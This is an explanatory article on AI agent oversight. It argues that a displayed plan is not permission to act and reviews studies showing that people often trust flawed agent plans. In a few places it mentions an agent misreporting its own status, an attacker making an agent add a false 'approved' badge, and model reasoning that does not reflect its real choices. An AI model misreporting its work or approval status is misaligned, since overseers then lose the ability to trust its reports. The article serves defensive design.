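# Separating the display of an AI agent's plan from authorisation to carry it out

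## What is the difference between a displayed plan and permission to carry it out?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as sending email, editing files or making payments. Before or while it works, an agent often shows people a plan, perhaps as a checklist or a flowchart. The plan describes actions, but the software that runs those actions controls whether each one can go ahead. Displaying a plan changes nothing in that software, so a person cannot tell from even a complete and tidy plan whether the system would carry out any of it.

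The distinction matters more as agents gain access to more everyday software. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) survey agents that operate browsers, desktops and file systems. They point out that a mistake in a chat often remains text, while the same mistake in live software can delete a file or make an unintended transfer. They also observe that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system exercises.

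### How a request becomes an effect

The language model cannot delete anything by itself. It produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests to run one named tool with stated arguments, such as "delete folder" with the argument "Photos 2019". According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *How tool use works*, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the requested operation and return the result to the conversation. The model can then use that result to choose its next request.

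An execution gate is a program outside the agent's control that allows, refuses or holds each tool call before it runs. Not every agent has one. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, treats tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. The specification recommends but does not require that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and it prescribes no particular interface. Products that follow the standard can therefore differ in whether they ask a person before each deletion.

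A candidate plan is a sequence or graph of steps that an agent has proposed but does not yet have permission to carry out. One step may need many tool calls or none, and this may not be clear when the agent makes the plan. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) give this as one reason why authorising agents is hard, since an agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after seeing intermediate results. In their example, an assistant preparing a report from approved records can process them locally or send them to a hosted service. Either route produces the report, but only the second discloses the records to another party, so permission for the first does not cover it.

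### An invented example: freeing storage space

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to free storage space. The agent looks through 40 folders, finds 12 that nobody has used for a year, and draws a graph of five boxes joined by arrows: list, select, copy to archive, delete, report.

Suppose the user's employer has set up the execution gate in one of two ways. In the first, the agent may read and copy files, but a person must approve any deletion. In the second, the agent also holds a grant, which is a standing permission that covers later actions within stated limits. This grant lets the agent delete any folder it has already copied to the archive.

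| Box in the graph | What runs | Gate, if deletion needs approval | Gate, if a grant covers deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Calls that read folder names and dates | Allows | Allows |
| Select | Nothing; the model picks 12 of 40 | No call to judge | No call to judge |
| Copy to archive | 12 copy calls | Allows | Allows |
| Delete | 12 delete calls | Holds | Allows |
| Report | Nothing outside the chat | No call to judge | No call to judge |

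The graph looks the same whether deletion is about to happen or is waiting for somebody's decision. The agent drew it from the user's request and the folder dates, and neither contains the employer's rule. A designer could add a padlock to the "delete" box, but the padlock would have to come from the gate, because one drawn by the agent would be just another part of the proposal.

A more detailed plan would not establish permission either. *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), a preprint from the company that develops the gate it describes, traces a single request to send an email. The gate first defers the email to a human. It denies the same email under a stricter policy, and also when the state of the system has changed. The decision depends on the action, the policy and the current state, and a plan reliably describes only the action.

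### The separation principle

Two papers from 2026 turn this observation into a design rule. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose a reference architecture for systems of agents. They define a plan as P = (V, E, φ, ω), where V is the set of steps, E the dependencies between them, φ the constraints and preconditions on each step, and ω the rules for recovering, escalating or stopping. None of these elements is a permission. They write that a plan "is not authorization to execute" and becomes executable only once the system has attached the required decisions about policy, authority, trust and confidence. The part of the system that authorises actions must not report that they have happened, and the separate part that carries them out must not widen its own authority. The paper is a draft and reports no large-scale test, so it shows how two engineers think this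 separation should work but cannot show that it works in practice.

*WebAgents* (Fenoglio, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to a harder case. It describes software that runs agent programs a user downloads from the web. A program may list what it needs, but the user grants or denies the permissions and chooses the model and tools. The software then freezes those choices into a "Run Plan". Unlike the storage graph, this plan already contains a record of the user's consent, yet *WebAgents* still calls it "preparation, not an independent permission token". Immediately before execution, the software checks again that the program, permissions and tools match the plan, and does not run the program if they don't.

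They tested this by injecting 716 violations, and the full system blocked every one while accepting all 295 harmless controls. With the final recheck switched off, it blocked only 31% of the 55 violations that concerned whether the plan matched what was about to run. They created the test catalogue themselves and simulated the models and services, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the system would handle real attacks. The comparison is still informative because the consent stayed in the plan throughout, yet most of the protection was lost without the recheck.

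### Five states of an action

An action such as deleting a folder can pass through five states: proposed, checked, authorised, executed and observed. A different component is responsible for each state, and a person needs a different record to confirm that the action has reached it.

The agent alone proposes an action, and the saved version of the plan is the record of that proposal. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that act in the physical world, calls this stage "intentionally agent-owned" and introduces a separate governance layer only afterwards. In that paper, a proposal consists of the capability the agent has selected, its parameters, and accompanying data such as a confidence level. A label of "95% confident" beside the delete box would be the agent's own estimate; it would not show that anyone had looked at the folder.

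An action becomes checked when a validator, a program that tests whether the plan is workable, has passed it. For the storage task, the validator might confirm that the archive has room for 12 folders and that copying comes before deletion. The record is the test result and the version of the plan that the validator tested. A pass means that the plan could work, but it does not give permission to carry it out. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent for a self-driving laboratory, where software designs experiments and runs them on an instrument. The software validates a custom method against the instrument's requirements before any approval panel appears. After validation the plan is still a draft, and nothing can reach the instrument until a human clicks "Approve".

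The gate sets the "authorised" state. The evidence for it is the gate's decision record, which gives the exact action, the decision, the time, and the approval or grant behind the decision. Fatmi's records also include the policy version and a digest of the system's state, so that an investigator can rerun the decision later. A tool's presence in the agent's list is not evidence of authorisation because, as Zhou and Zhang write, a tool's availability shows only what the agent can invoke.

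An action can have approval without authorisation, or the reverse. An approval is a recorded yes to something that an approver saw. If the user approves the deletion on Tuesday and the employer withdraws deletion rights on Wednesday, the approval still exists, but the gate should refuse the deletion. Under the standing grant, the gate will allow the deletion even though nobody has seen this plan. Tying an approval to the exact action that runs requires a further technical link, called binding. The laboratory system combines approval and authorisation. Its panel shows the sample wells that the agent may use, the objective, the method and a budget of injections. One click approves all of these, and the agent then works without further sign-off while the software checks each submission against those limits. The plan's status moves from draft to approved, then executing, then completed. If the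 human denies the plan, it stays a draft.

Different systems use status words differently. In Sharma and Shah's lifecycle, a task becomes "authorized" before it becomes "planned", because "authorized" means that policy permits the agent to look for tools and make a plan. A dashboard built on that lifecycle could correctly describe the storage task as authorised before the agent had started its plan.

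The component that runs the tool carries out the action, and its log of the calls it made is the record of what was executed. That log is stronger evidence than a tick the agent places beside its own step. It has to be separate from the plan because runs depart from plans when a call fails, the agent retries, or it finds another route. Sharma and Shah require that retries and revised plans never erase failed attempts from the history. WebAgents writes a separate "Run Record" and leaves the Run Plan unaltered, so a reviewer can compare the configuration the user authorised with what a particular run used and produced.

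Finally, "observed" refers to the state of the world after the action, as reported by a source other than the agent. For the storage task, this would be a fresh listing from the file system, showing 28 folders in place and 12 intact copies in the archive. The listing can contradict the log, for instance if the delete tool returned "success" for a folder that another program then restored. But it cannot replace the gate's record. Zhou and Zhang stress that finishing a task does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority. All 12 folders may be in the archive, and the space free as the user wished, even if nobody permitted the deletion.

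### The forms a plan display takes

Agent products now commonly show their plans to users. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) identifies "visible thoughts, plans, and actions" as a design pattern and includes examples in which the user can edit the plan before execution. A plan can appear as a checklist, a graph of steps joined by arrows, a timeline, or part of an operations dashboard, which is a screen for people who supervise running agents. It can also be drawn as a path, such as a line on a map for a delivery robot or a trail across a screenshot that marks where an agent will click.

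A checklist is the quickest format to read, but it hides most of the plan's structure. A step graph shows which steps depend on which. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) presents one, called AMBIPOM, in which people can add, delete and reconnect steps directly. Each step has a card showing the agent responsible, the task, its status, editable inputs and outputs, and logs once it has run. Timelines show progress better. The one in *Plover* (2026), a system for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, marks steps as completed, active or failed.

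These fields cover what an agent proposes and what it has done. As the papers describe them, neither the card nor the timeline has a field for who or what permitted a step. This isn't a defect in tools built for steering an agent, but a viewer has to guess whether a step was authorised.

### Why show plans at all

Displaying a plan lets people correct a misunderstanding before it causes harm. Suppose one of the 12 unused folders holds tax papers that the owner would open only in an audit. The agent cannot tell this from the date of last use. If the owner sees the folder's name in the plan, they can take it off the list in a few seconds. After the deletion, somebody would have to notice the loss and restore the archive copy, assuming that copy is sound. The display helps only if it includes the detail that the agent got wrong. Five boxes labelled "list" to "report" would not help the owner,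 because they leave out the folder names.

In *How might AI agents create space for planning before action?*, a design post about GOV.UK services, Downs reaches a similar view from research with people who act on behalf of others, such as carers, teachers and charity workers. At a cancer care centre, the researchers watched staff deliberately delay action so that people had time to talk and explore first. Downs concludes that a plan is a working space and "not a contract", and that moving from plan to action should be a deliberate choice. The mock-ups show "preview this plan" and "start this plan" as separate options, with a swipe to confirm. These are sketches, and Downs reports no measurements of whether they help users catch more errors. Some products create a similar pause with a planning mode, in which the agent is meant to propose actions without changing anything.

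Plans remain useful after work begins. Participants in *Plover*'s early research struggled to track changes to a plan and to understand how their interventions affected a run. The system therefore keeps the current plan separate from any proposed revision, so that a user can judge the revision before committing to it.

The display still doesn't control what the agent does, and it can do harm if people come to trust a wrong plan because they can see it. Editing the plan doesn't control the agent either. If the owner removes the tax folder from the graph, the folder is safe only if something enforces the edit. If the agent copies the folder and calls the delete tool anyway, a gate that checks only the standing grant will allow the call.

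## Does seeing a plan make people trust it too much?

People often trust flawed plans. In the largest experiment on the question, participants trusted them about as readily as sound ones. It is less clear that seeing a plan causes this trust, because the studies so far lack a comparison group that saw no plan.

People's trust in an AI system affects whether they accept its output. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked doctors to diagnose cases with help from a simulated AI assistant. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Accepting an AI system's wrong output is called overreliance. But doctors with low trust also rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A good plan display therefore has to help people tell sound plans from flawed ones, rather than make them warier of every plan.

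### Judging a plan before it runs

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a study in which 248 people recruited online each did six everyday tasks with an agent. The agent wrote a numbered plan for each task, and software then turned each main step into one tool call in a simulated environment. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers rated three of the agent's plans flawless and found faults in the other three.

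Participants fell into four groups, depending on whether they could edit the plan and whether they could correct each tool call as it came up. Those who could edit the plan could reword, add or delete steps, or split one step into two. The table below covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor correct tool calls. The trust column is derived from the study's published scores for how often trust matched the plan's rating.

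| Task | Plan rating (out of 5) | Participants who trusted the plan | Runs that ended correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | 2 | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 3 | 79% | 78% |
| TV repair booking | 3 | 90% | 44% |
| Changing an alarm | 5 | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 5 | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 5 | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a flawless one. Across all four groups, there was almost no correlation between a plan's rating and people's trust in it (0.056).

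The individual tasks complicate this result. The currency plan put both trades into one main step. The software made only one call per main step, so the second trade never happened. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan mentioned both trades and read well as English. Participants who trusted it had overlooked a technical detail about how the software would interpret the plan.

The credit card plan contained a step that did not match the intended action, yet it usually worked. The study counts trust in that plan as misplaced, although most people who trusted it got the outcome they expected. The Japan plan earned full marks, so the study counts trust in it as well placed, but the plan failed in 94% of runs, mainly because the agent chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

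Letting people edit the plans did not solve the problem. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan, though one participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". On the currency task, 10% of runs were correct in one editing group and 13% in the other, up from zero without editing, so most people still failed to split the faulty step. On the alarm task, edits damaged a sound plan. Correct runs fell from 95% and 89% in the two groups without editing to 75% and 82% in the two with it. People who could edit reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plans, but their trust did not match plan quality any better.

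Better judgement would have helped most with the worst plans. Runs based on plans rated 1 or 2 succeeded 1.8% of the time, compared with 59% for plans rated 3 or 4 and about two-thirds for flawless plans. Catching a badly formed plan could therefore prevent an almost certain failure, while perfecting a slightly faulty one brought a much smaller gain.

All three flawed plans in the study belonged to tasks that people considered riskier, so it is hard to separate the effect of a plan's quality from the effect of its subject. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now several generations old. Current agents probably make fewer crude planning errors, which would make trust in their plans more justified, but the remaining errors could be harder to spot.

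A smaller experiment suggests that people can judge plans when they can check every step. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, showed 30 people plans for a robot that carries balls between rooms. The plans from a conventional planning program, which searches for a valid sequence of moves, were all correct, while half of GPT-4o's were. Before learning whether a plan worked, participants gave the conventional planner an average trust score of 5.68 out of 7, compared with 3.97 for GPT-4o.

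Part of that gap may come from feedback, because participants saw two plans from each planner and learned the result of the first before rating the second. Still, they judged an average of 1.52 out of 2 GPT-4o plans correctly, compared with 1 expected from guessing. In this puzzle, a reader can check whether the robot is in the right room before it picks up a ball. In the currency task, anyone who had forgotten how the software divided up a plan could not check a plan this way. Overreliance may therefore depend heavily on whether readers know the rules a plan must follow.

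Chen and colleagues also tested whether revising a plan changes how people judge it. Participants chose one of two lines in the plan, and GPT-4o rewrote everything from that line onwards. With revision, trust averaged 4.45, compared with 3.85 without it, and participants made an average of 1.38 correct judgements out of 2, compared with 1.52. Neither difference was statistically significant, so these results can't establish the researchers' suggestion that people may assume a revised plan has been corrected.

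Explanations had no significant effect on trust either. They did raise correct judgements to 1.76 out of 2, a significant increase. However, participants read in the explanation whether the plan was right or wrong before deciding whether to accept it, while those who saw plans without explanations learned this only after deciding. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that explanations help people find errors for themselves.

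### Reviewing a finished run

Many displays combine the plan with a record of what the agent did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people find errors in such displays. It reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a research system whose agent works in a web browser. Users can edit the plan before it runs, take over the browser and approve consequential actions.

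In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent had estimated a youth price that it could not find. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure. Participants found the step-by-step record long and repetitive, and several had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to check.

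The second study replaced the long record with three kinds of summary, which the researchers made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, another was a short text with links to evidence, and the third was a specification that listed what a correct answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged whether a finished answer was right.

Participants recognised wrong answers in 9 of 23 judgements (39%) with the flowchart, 12 (52%) with the linked text and 15 (65%) with the specification, so only six judgements separate the best design from the worst. Each design had its own set of questions, and the flowchart's may have been harder. Participants also spent longer on the specification, averaging 525 seconds per question compared with 391 for the flowchart, and opened the full record twice as often. The three summaries contained different information, so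 the flowchart's poor result cannot be attributed to its visual format.

Half of the participants defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One explained that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But looking at the process also helped people find errors. Another participant correctly rejected an answer because the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, even though the question required it.

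For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the specification to the full record and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original. Half of the answers were wrong.

- When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The effect size, Hedges' g, was -0.65, meaning that the difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Its 95% confidence interval ran from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no improvement.
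- Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, an effect of just 0.18.
- When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. This effect was 0.85, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.88.

The published averages also imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface. Better organisation made participants more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, but did not reduce the number they accepted. This may be because the new interface put a green tick beside each requirement the agent had recorded as complete, even where that record was wrong.

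The study had only 12 participants, so its result is better treated as a warning than as a reliable estimate. Participants were also reviewing finished work and could compare the answer with screenshots and websites. Someone approving a proposed plan has no result to inspect, so their task may be even harder.

### What makes a flawed plan convincing?

One explanation is that people treat a coherent sequence of steps as evidence that the plan is correct. The comments from Magentic-UI's reviewers and the high trust in the currency plan support this. So does a study of the explanations that language models give for their answers, in which people who agreed with a model's answer and trusted it more also found fewer errors in its reasoning (*Critical or Compliant?*, 2025).

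In that study's statistical model, a contradiction (coefficient 2.59) or an invented fact (2.47) raised the chance of detection far more than an omission did (1.33). This matters for plans because many dangerous faults are omissions. The example plan for freeing storage space reads smoothly even though it has no step to check that the archive copies will open.

These findings make the coherence explanation plausible for agent plans but do not test it directly. A direct test would compare how people judge a tidy and an untidy version of the same flawed plan. People's stated reasons are a weak substitute, since reviewers who correctly accepted an answer also said the process looked reasonable.

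Readers may also miss an error without being biased, because the display may not show it. In the Magentic-UI study, one agent's log recorded three items added to a restaurant order when the browser showed only two, and the participant believed the log. The Japan trip is an even clearer case. The plan was correct and the agent made the mistake later, when it selected an itinerary, so reading the plan more carefully could not have revealed it.

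This possible cause has the firmest support from work on agents, because the researchers could identify the errors and see that the display omitted them. Showing more detail only partly helps. The full Magentic-UI record contained much of the evidence people needed, but its length discouraged them from looking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that merely listing and summarising steps creates "an illusion of accountability".

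### Does a graph persuade by itself?

Boxes and arrows may also make a plan more believable, whatever they contain. In 2014, Aner Tal and Brian Wansink published experiments that tested a similar idea with charts. People read a claim about a new drug, either as text alone or with a simple bar chart of the same numbers. According to Mic's *Want to Change Someone's Mind?*, 67% of people who read only the text believed the claim, compared with 97% of those who also saw the chart.

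The researchers argued that the chart persuaded people because it looked scientific. In *looks like science must be true* (The Jury Expert, 2015), they compared its effect with an earlier finding that obscure scientific terms made unproven supplements seem more beneficial.

Later experiments did not support the claim. Dragicevic and Jansen, in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018), repeated the chart experiments four times with 623 people in total. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and in some cases less. The chart also seemed to help people understand the size of the drug's effect slightly better.

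That result suggests that the chart in the original study may have increased belief in the drug by helping people understand how large its effect was. Tal and Wansink had tried to rule out this explanation by asking people to recall a percentage about half an hour later, but Dragicevic and Jansen point out that this tests memory rather than understanding.

The *Blinded with science* entry in FORRT's atlas of replications lists only one replication and records it as failed. Journals have also retracted several of Wansink's other papers, though they had not retracted this one when Discover published *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some Ironic Retractions*. The original experiments are therefore a poor basis for claiming that a graph makes an agent's plan persuasive. But the failure to replicate doesn't show that plan graphs are harmless, because a bar chart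 of two numbers is very different from a diagram of dependent steps.

A newer experiment addresses the question more directly. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, gave 204 people questions along with an AI system's answers and reasoning. The software generated the reasoning as either text or an interactive graph from the same argument, so the content varied much less than in the Magentic-UI comparison, although the graph showed shortened statements until the user asked for more.

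Trust calibration is how well people's trust matches whether the AI system is right. Graphs improved it for verbal questions but worsened it for visual ones. Yet people found the graphs more demanding and less satisfying on verbal questions, and more engaging and helpful on visual ones. A product team that chose between a checklist and a step graph by asking users which they liked could easily pick the one that leads to worse calibration.

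Wang and colleagues studied explanations of answers, not proposals for action. Their results are evidence against a general rule that graphs inflate trust, but they don't show how a graph affects trust in an agent's plan. The claim that showing such a plan as a graph in itself makes it more convincing is still a conjecture.

### What people gain from seeing a plan

Hiding plans would create problems of its own. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 computer science students to complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can work with files and send messages. Students trusted the agent least when the task was to write and send an email to a professor (3.10 out of 5), and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They regretted handing over work when the agent acted without a preview, even if they considered the result a success.

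This shows that people want to see consequential actions before they happen. The students did not try a version of the agent with a preview, so this is not evidence that people would judge one well.

There is some evidence that people improve an agent's work when they can step in. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, earlier studies of Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, which all let people steer an agent, found better performance than when agents worked fully autonomously. These systems combine visible plans with other controls, such as taking over the browser, so the plan display may account for only part of the improvement. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' own first study, seven of the 12 participants added personal preferences during the planning stage, which even a more capable agent could not have supplied unaided.

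The timing of the intervention also matters. On the Japan task in He and colleagues' experiment, people who could correct each tool call saw the itinerary the agent was about to choose, and they raised the share of correct runs from 6% to 23%. Editing the plan made no such difference, because the plan was already right.

A display could also present reasons to doubt the plan. Srinivasan and Thomason had their assistant offer arguments against its own advice when a user's trust was high and arguments in favour when trust was low. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38%. Forced pauses also reduced overreliance. The experiments used medical diagnoses and science questions, so it is unclear whether the same methods work for a plan with a dozen steps.

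### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better experiment would show the same plans as text or as a graph, with the wording and level of detail held constant. It would also vary whether an independent checker had vetted the plan, and the display would state this truthfully. That gives four groups:

| | Nobody has vetted the plan | A checker has vetted the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Text** | Plain steps, marked as unchecked | Plain steps, with the result of the check |
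| **Graph** | The same steps as a graph, marked as unchecked | The same graph, with the result of the check |

If graphic form persuades by itself, people should accept more unvetted plans as graphs than as text. The most informative comparison would be between unvetted graphs and vetted text. If people accepted both at similar rates, that would suggest that showing a plan as a graph increases trust about as much as vetting it. A further group that saw only the agent's request to proceed, without a plan, would show whether displaying a plan increases acceptance at all.

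Every group would need to judge both sound and flawed plans. If people accept a share *s* of the sound plans and a share *f* of the flawed ones, the difference *s* − *f* measures how well they tell the two apart. A graph that raises both shares by 10 points has made people more accepting without improving their judgement, while one that raises *s* and lowers *f* has helped them understand the plans. In the group of 63 that could neither edit nor intervene, the difference was about one percentage point, based on He and colleagues' figures.

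The researchers could also test the coherence explanation by scrambling how some plans are presented while keeping the same faults. They could test for hidden errors by placing some faults in the plan and others only in the tool calls that follow. Seeing only the plan could help people catch the faults in it, but not those that appear only in the tool calls.

Researchers should also ask participants whether anybody has checked the plan and whether the system will carry it out without asking again. The three main studies left out these questions and measured trust in a planner, a plan or a result. A person can think a plan is correct and still know it needs permission, or can doubt the plan while assuming somebody else has already approved it.

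Such an experiment would need far more than 12 people. He et al. calculated that a four-group design requires 244 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even 244 would be too few if the effect of a plan graph is as small as the effect Dragicevic and Jansen found of charts on understanding.

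## Which parts of a graph or dashboard make a proposal look approved?

Even if boxes and arrows aren't persuasive in themselves, a plan display can mislead people by leaving out information that shows whether anyone has approved the plan, or by using colours and words that people associate with work already under way. Both faults can arise when software converts the agent's output for display, and developers may not notice them.

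### How a plan loses its status on the way to the screen

Suppose the storage agent writes its plan as five steps, each with a name, a tool, the arguments for that tool and a list of the steps that must come first. The plan contains no gate decision, because the gate has not yet received a call to evaluate. It may also lack an author, version number or expiry time, unless the developer requires them.

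A layout program then positions the boxes. It needs only their labels and the arrows between them, so the developer may give it nothing else. The 12 tool calls that each delete a named folder appear on screen as one box labelled "delete", without the name of the tax folder.

OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* documents a graph that developers use to inspect what an agent has run. Each box shows the operation's category, name and duration, with a red "ERR" badge if it failed. The software cuts names to 37 characters, so a step called "Delete folders after copy to archive except tax papers" would appear without "except tax papers". The documentation lists no place in the box for the call's arguments or for who permitted it, although clicking the box opens a panel with more details.

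These gaps do limited harm in a record of past work, because the viewer knows that the calls ran. They become more serious if a product uses the same style for a plan. OpenSearch colours boxes by type of operation, with purple for tools, red for retrieval and green for embeddings, which turn text into numbers for searching. The colours don't show whether a step has failed or passed a check. This scheme is sensible for debugging, but a manager who sees a proposed plan in these colours could take green to mean "approved". Someone used to seeing live runs drawn this way could also assume that a proposed step is already running.

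Arrows can cause a similar confusion. In OpenSearch, an arrow leads from an operation to one it contains or started, while in a plan it usually means that one step depends on another. An arrow from "copy" to "delete" can easily suggest that finishing the copying permits the deletion, although neither kind of arrow means that.

The graph also tends to leave out the options the agent rejected. The storage agent might have considered compressing the folders in place, which would free less space but delete nothing. A reader who sees only the chosen option may not think of the safer one, or may assume that somebody has already compared the two. Showing every rejected option would clutter the screen, so a designer might include only the main alternative and the agent's reason for rejecting it.

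Sometimes the agent builds the dashboard as well as the plan it shows. In *Agentic Dashboards*, Lee, Kuo and Ma (2026) propose dashboards in which an agent chooses the analysis, the charts and the links between them while an expert asks questions. They warn that such a dashboard "may appear correct even when the underlying analysis is flawed". They add that when an agent's results are scattered across a conversation, warnings and checks can lose their context. For example, a message that the archive has enough room might stay on screen after the agent revises the plan from 12 folders to 20.

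As a remedy, the paper proposes keeping the data, assumptions and checks beside each result, though it notes that a traceable analysis can still be wrong. It argues for this design through an imagined air quality investigation, so it gives reasons to expect these failures but doesn't measure how often they happen.

Finally, a screenshot of the plan pasted into a team chat will look the same after the user has removed the tax folder or the employer has withdrawn deletion rights. A version number and expiry time in the image would help readers recognise an old copy. A link to the live record would be better, but only for people with access to it.

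### The storage plan drawn twice

Suppose again that the agent may copy files but needs approval to delete them. A misleading graph of the plan might be titled "Storage clean-up" and have five boxes with green outlines. The "List" and "Select" boxes have ticks, and a progress bar above them shows "2 of 5 complete". The fourth box is labelled "Delete old folders" and has a green "95% confident" badge. Below the graph is a "Continue" button.

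Nothing in this drawing is strictly false. The agent has listed the folders and chosen 12, and 95% is its own estimate. Yet a busy reader could conclude that somebody had checked the deletion and that it would soon start. A corrected drawing would make these changes:

| Misleading drawing | Corrected drawing | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "Storage clean-up" | "Candidate plan, version 3", with its author, time and expiry | Readers can recognise a proposal and spot an old copy |
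| Five green outlines | Filled box for executed, solid outline for authorised, dashed outline for proposed, each with the word | Readers need not guess what a colour means |
| Ticks on "List" and "Select" | "Executed: read 40 folders" on "List" only | The log contains calls for listing, but selecting made none |
| "Copy to archive" | "Authorised by standing rule: copy 12 folders" | The gate will allow this step without asking anyone |
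| "Delete old folders" | "Proposed: permanently delete 12 folders", with their names | The owner can find the tax folder |
| "95% confident" | "Needs approval. Nobody has approved this." | The gate's rule replaces the agent's estimate |
| Nothing about the copies | "Unknown: whether the archive copies will open" | A blank could look like a successful check |
| One route | "Alternative: compress the folders in place" | Readers can consider a safer option |
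| "Continue" | "Allow deletion of these 12 folders" | The person knows what the click will permit |

If a standing grant covered deletion, the misleading drawing would stay the same. In the corrected drawing, the fourth box would have a solid outline and the words "Authorised by standing grant: will run without asking". It would have no approval button, because the deletion would need no further approval. A user who wanted to keep the tax folder would need a way to stop the agent.

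The word "authorised" can also become outdated if the employer changes the rule, so the drawing should show when the software last checked with the gate.

### How flight computers mark a modified route

Flight computers make a similar distinction. A pilot can enter a new route and study it while the aircraft continues to follow the old one. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, changing the route puts the word MOD in reverse highlighting before the page title to show that the changes "are not yet executed". An ERASE prompt also appears, and pressing it restores the original route. The runway list also has separate labels, according to the *Flight Crew Operations Manual*, with SEL for selected and ACT for active.

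The map can also show whether a route change is active. A manual from Aerowinx, which makes a flight simulator, describes a display that shows a modified course as a dashed white line. The modification becomes active when the pilot presses a key labelled EXEC. If a new waypoint doesn't connect to the rest of the route, the 737's computer shows empty boxes where the missing waypoint should go, so the crew can see that the route is incomplete.

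The ACTIVATE label works less well. It appears on the screen when a route is inactive, but the *Flight Crew Operations Manual* explains that pressing it only arms the execute function. The pilot still has to press EXEC to activate the route. The separate key gives the crew a chance to stop, but a newcomer could reasonably think that pressing ACTIVATE had already activated the route.

These manuals are good evidence that the separation is practical, since crews can prepare and discard a route without following it. They don't show how many mistakes the separation prevents. MOD and EXEC also don't check whether a route is sensible, so a pilot can activate a wrong waypoint as easily as a correct one.

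The comparison with agents is also limited, because pilots train on these displays and see the same few symbols on every flight, whereas someone who uses an agent once a month may not remember what a dashed line means. Crews can change a route after activating it, but an agent's user may not be able to recover a deleted folder.

### Taking status from the gate

The storage drawing and the aircraft displays suggest several rules for displaying candidate plans. Nobody appears to have tested any of these rules on people by comparing a display that follows it with one that breaks it, so the support for them is mainly argument, with some indirect evidence from user studies.

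Most importantly, a step's status should come from the execution gate or the tool's log, never from the agent. Otherwise, an agent that misunderstands its permissions will repeat the mistake in the display, and an attacker who controls the agent could make it add an "approved" badge.

*AudAgent* (Zheng, Chen and Hu, 2025) demonstrates part of this approach. The tool monitors data passing into and out of an agent and compares it with the agent's privacy policy. It draws a graph from these observed events, without using the agent's own account of its work, and highlights violations as they happen. But it uses several language models to turn the written policy into rules, and another program to recognise sensitive data. Both steps can introduce mistakes, so a status taken from outside the agent is more independent but can still be wrong.

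A green checkmark could make a plan look approved, because it is a common symbol for something that has passed a check. Yocco, however, suggests in *Designing For Agentic AI* that a green checkmark can show that an agent is highly confident in its plan, and a yellow question mark that it is uncertain, to help people decide which plans to examine more closely. The plain words "agent's estimate: 95%" would give the same information with less risk of confusion.

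People who used Magentic-UI's interface with green ticks had misplaced confidence, which is some reason to be cautious about such marks. The researchers changed other parts of the interface too, so the ticks may not have been the cause.

Following this rule takes extra engineering when steps in the plan have not yet become calls. The developer must either generate the exact calls in advance, so that the gate can assess them, or label those steps "not yet assessed". Labelling takes less work, but a display full of such labels won't help anyone decide what to inspect.

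### Keeping proposed, authorised and executed steps apart

A display can separate these states reliably only if the software stores them separately. In a single list of steps, the agent might overwrite "proposed" with "done", leaving no record of whether anyone permitted the action. *Input threats*, part of a guide from the software security organisation OWASP, recommends one log for the agent's stated plan and reasoning and another for its actions. The action log includes the target, the arguments, the gate's decision to permit or deny, and the outcome. It should be stored where the agent cannot modify it.

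The guide also cautions that a model's written reasoning is an output and may not reflect how the model reached its choice. The same caution applies to the reason an agent gives for rejecting an alternative.

Each state needs its own style and word. Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), guidance from Amazon Web Services for designers of AI products, recommends giving the result of a request in text as well as colour, to help people who use screen readers or cannot distinguish the colours. It suggests the labels "Approved", "Rejected", "Approved automatically" and "Request expired". "Approved automatically" is especially useful because it prevents readers from assuming that a person looked at the request. When a request expires, the message should also state what did not happen, as in "Nothing was deployed".

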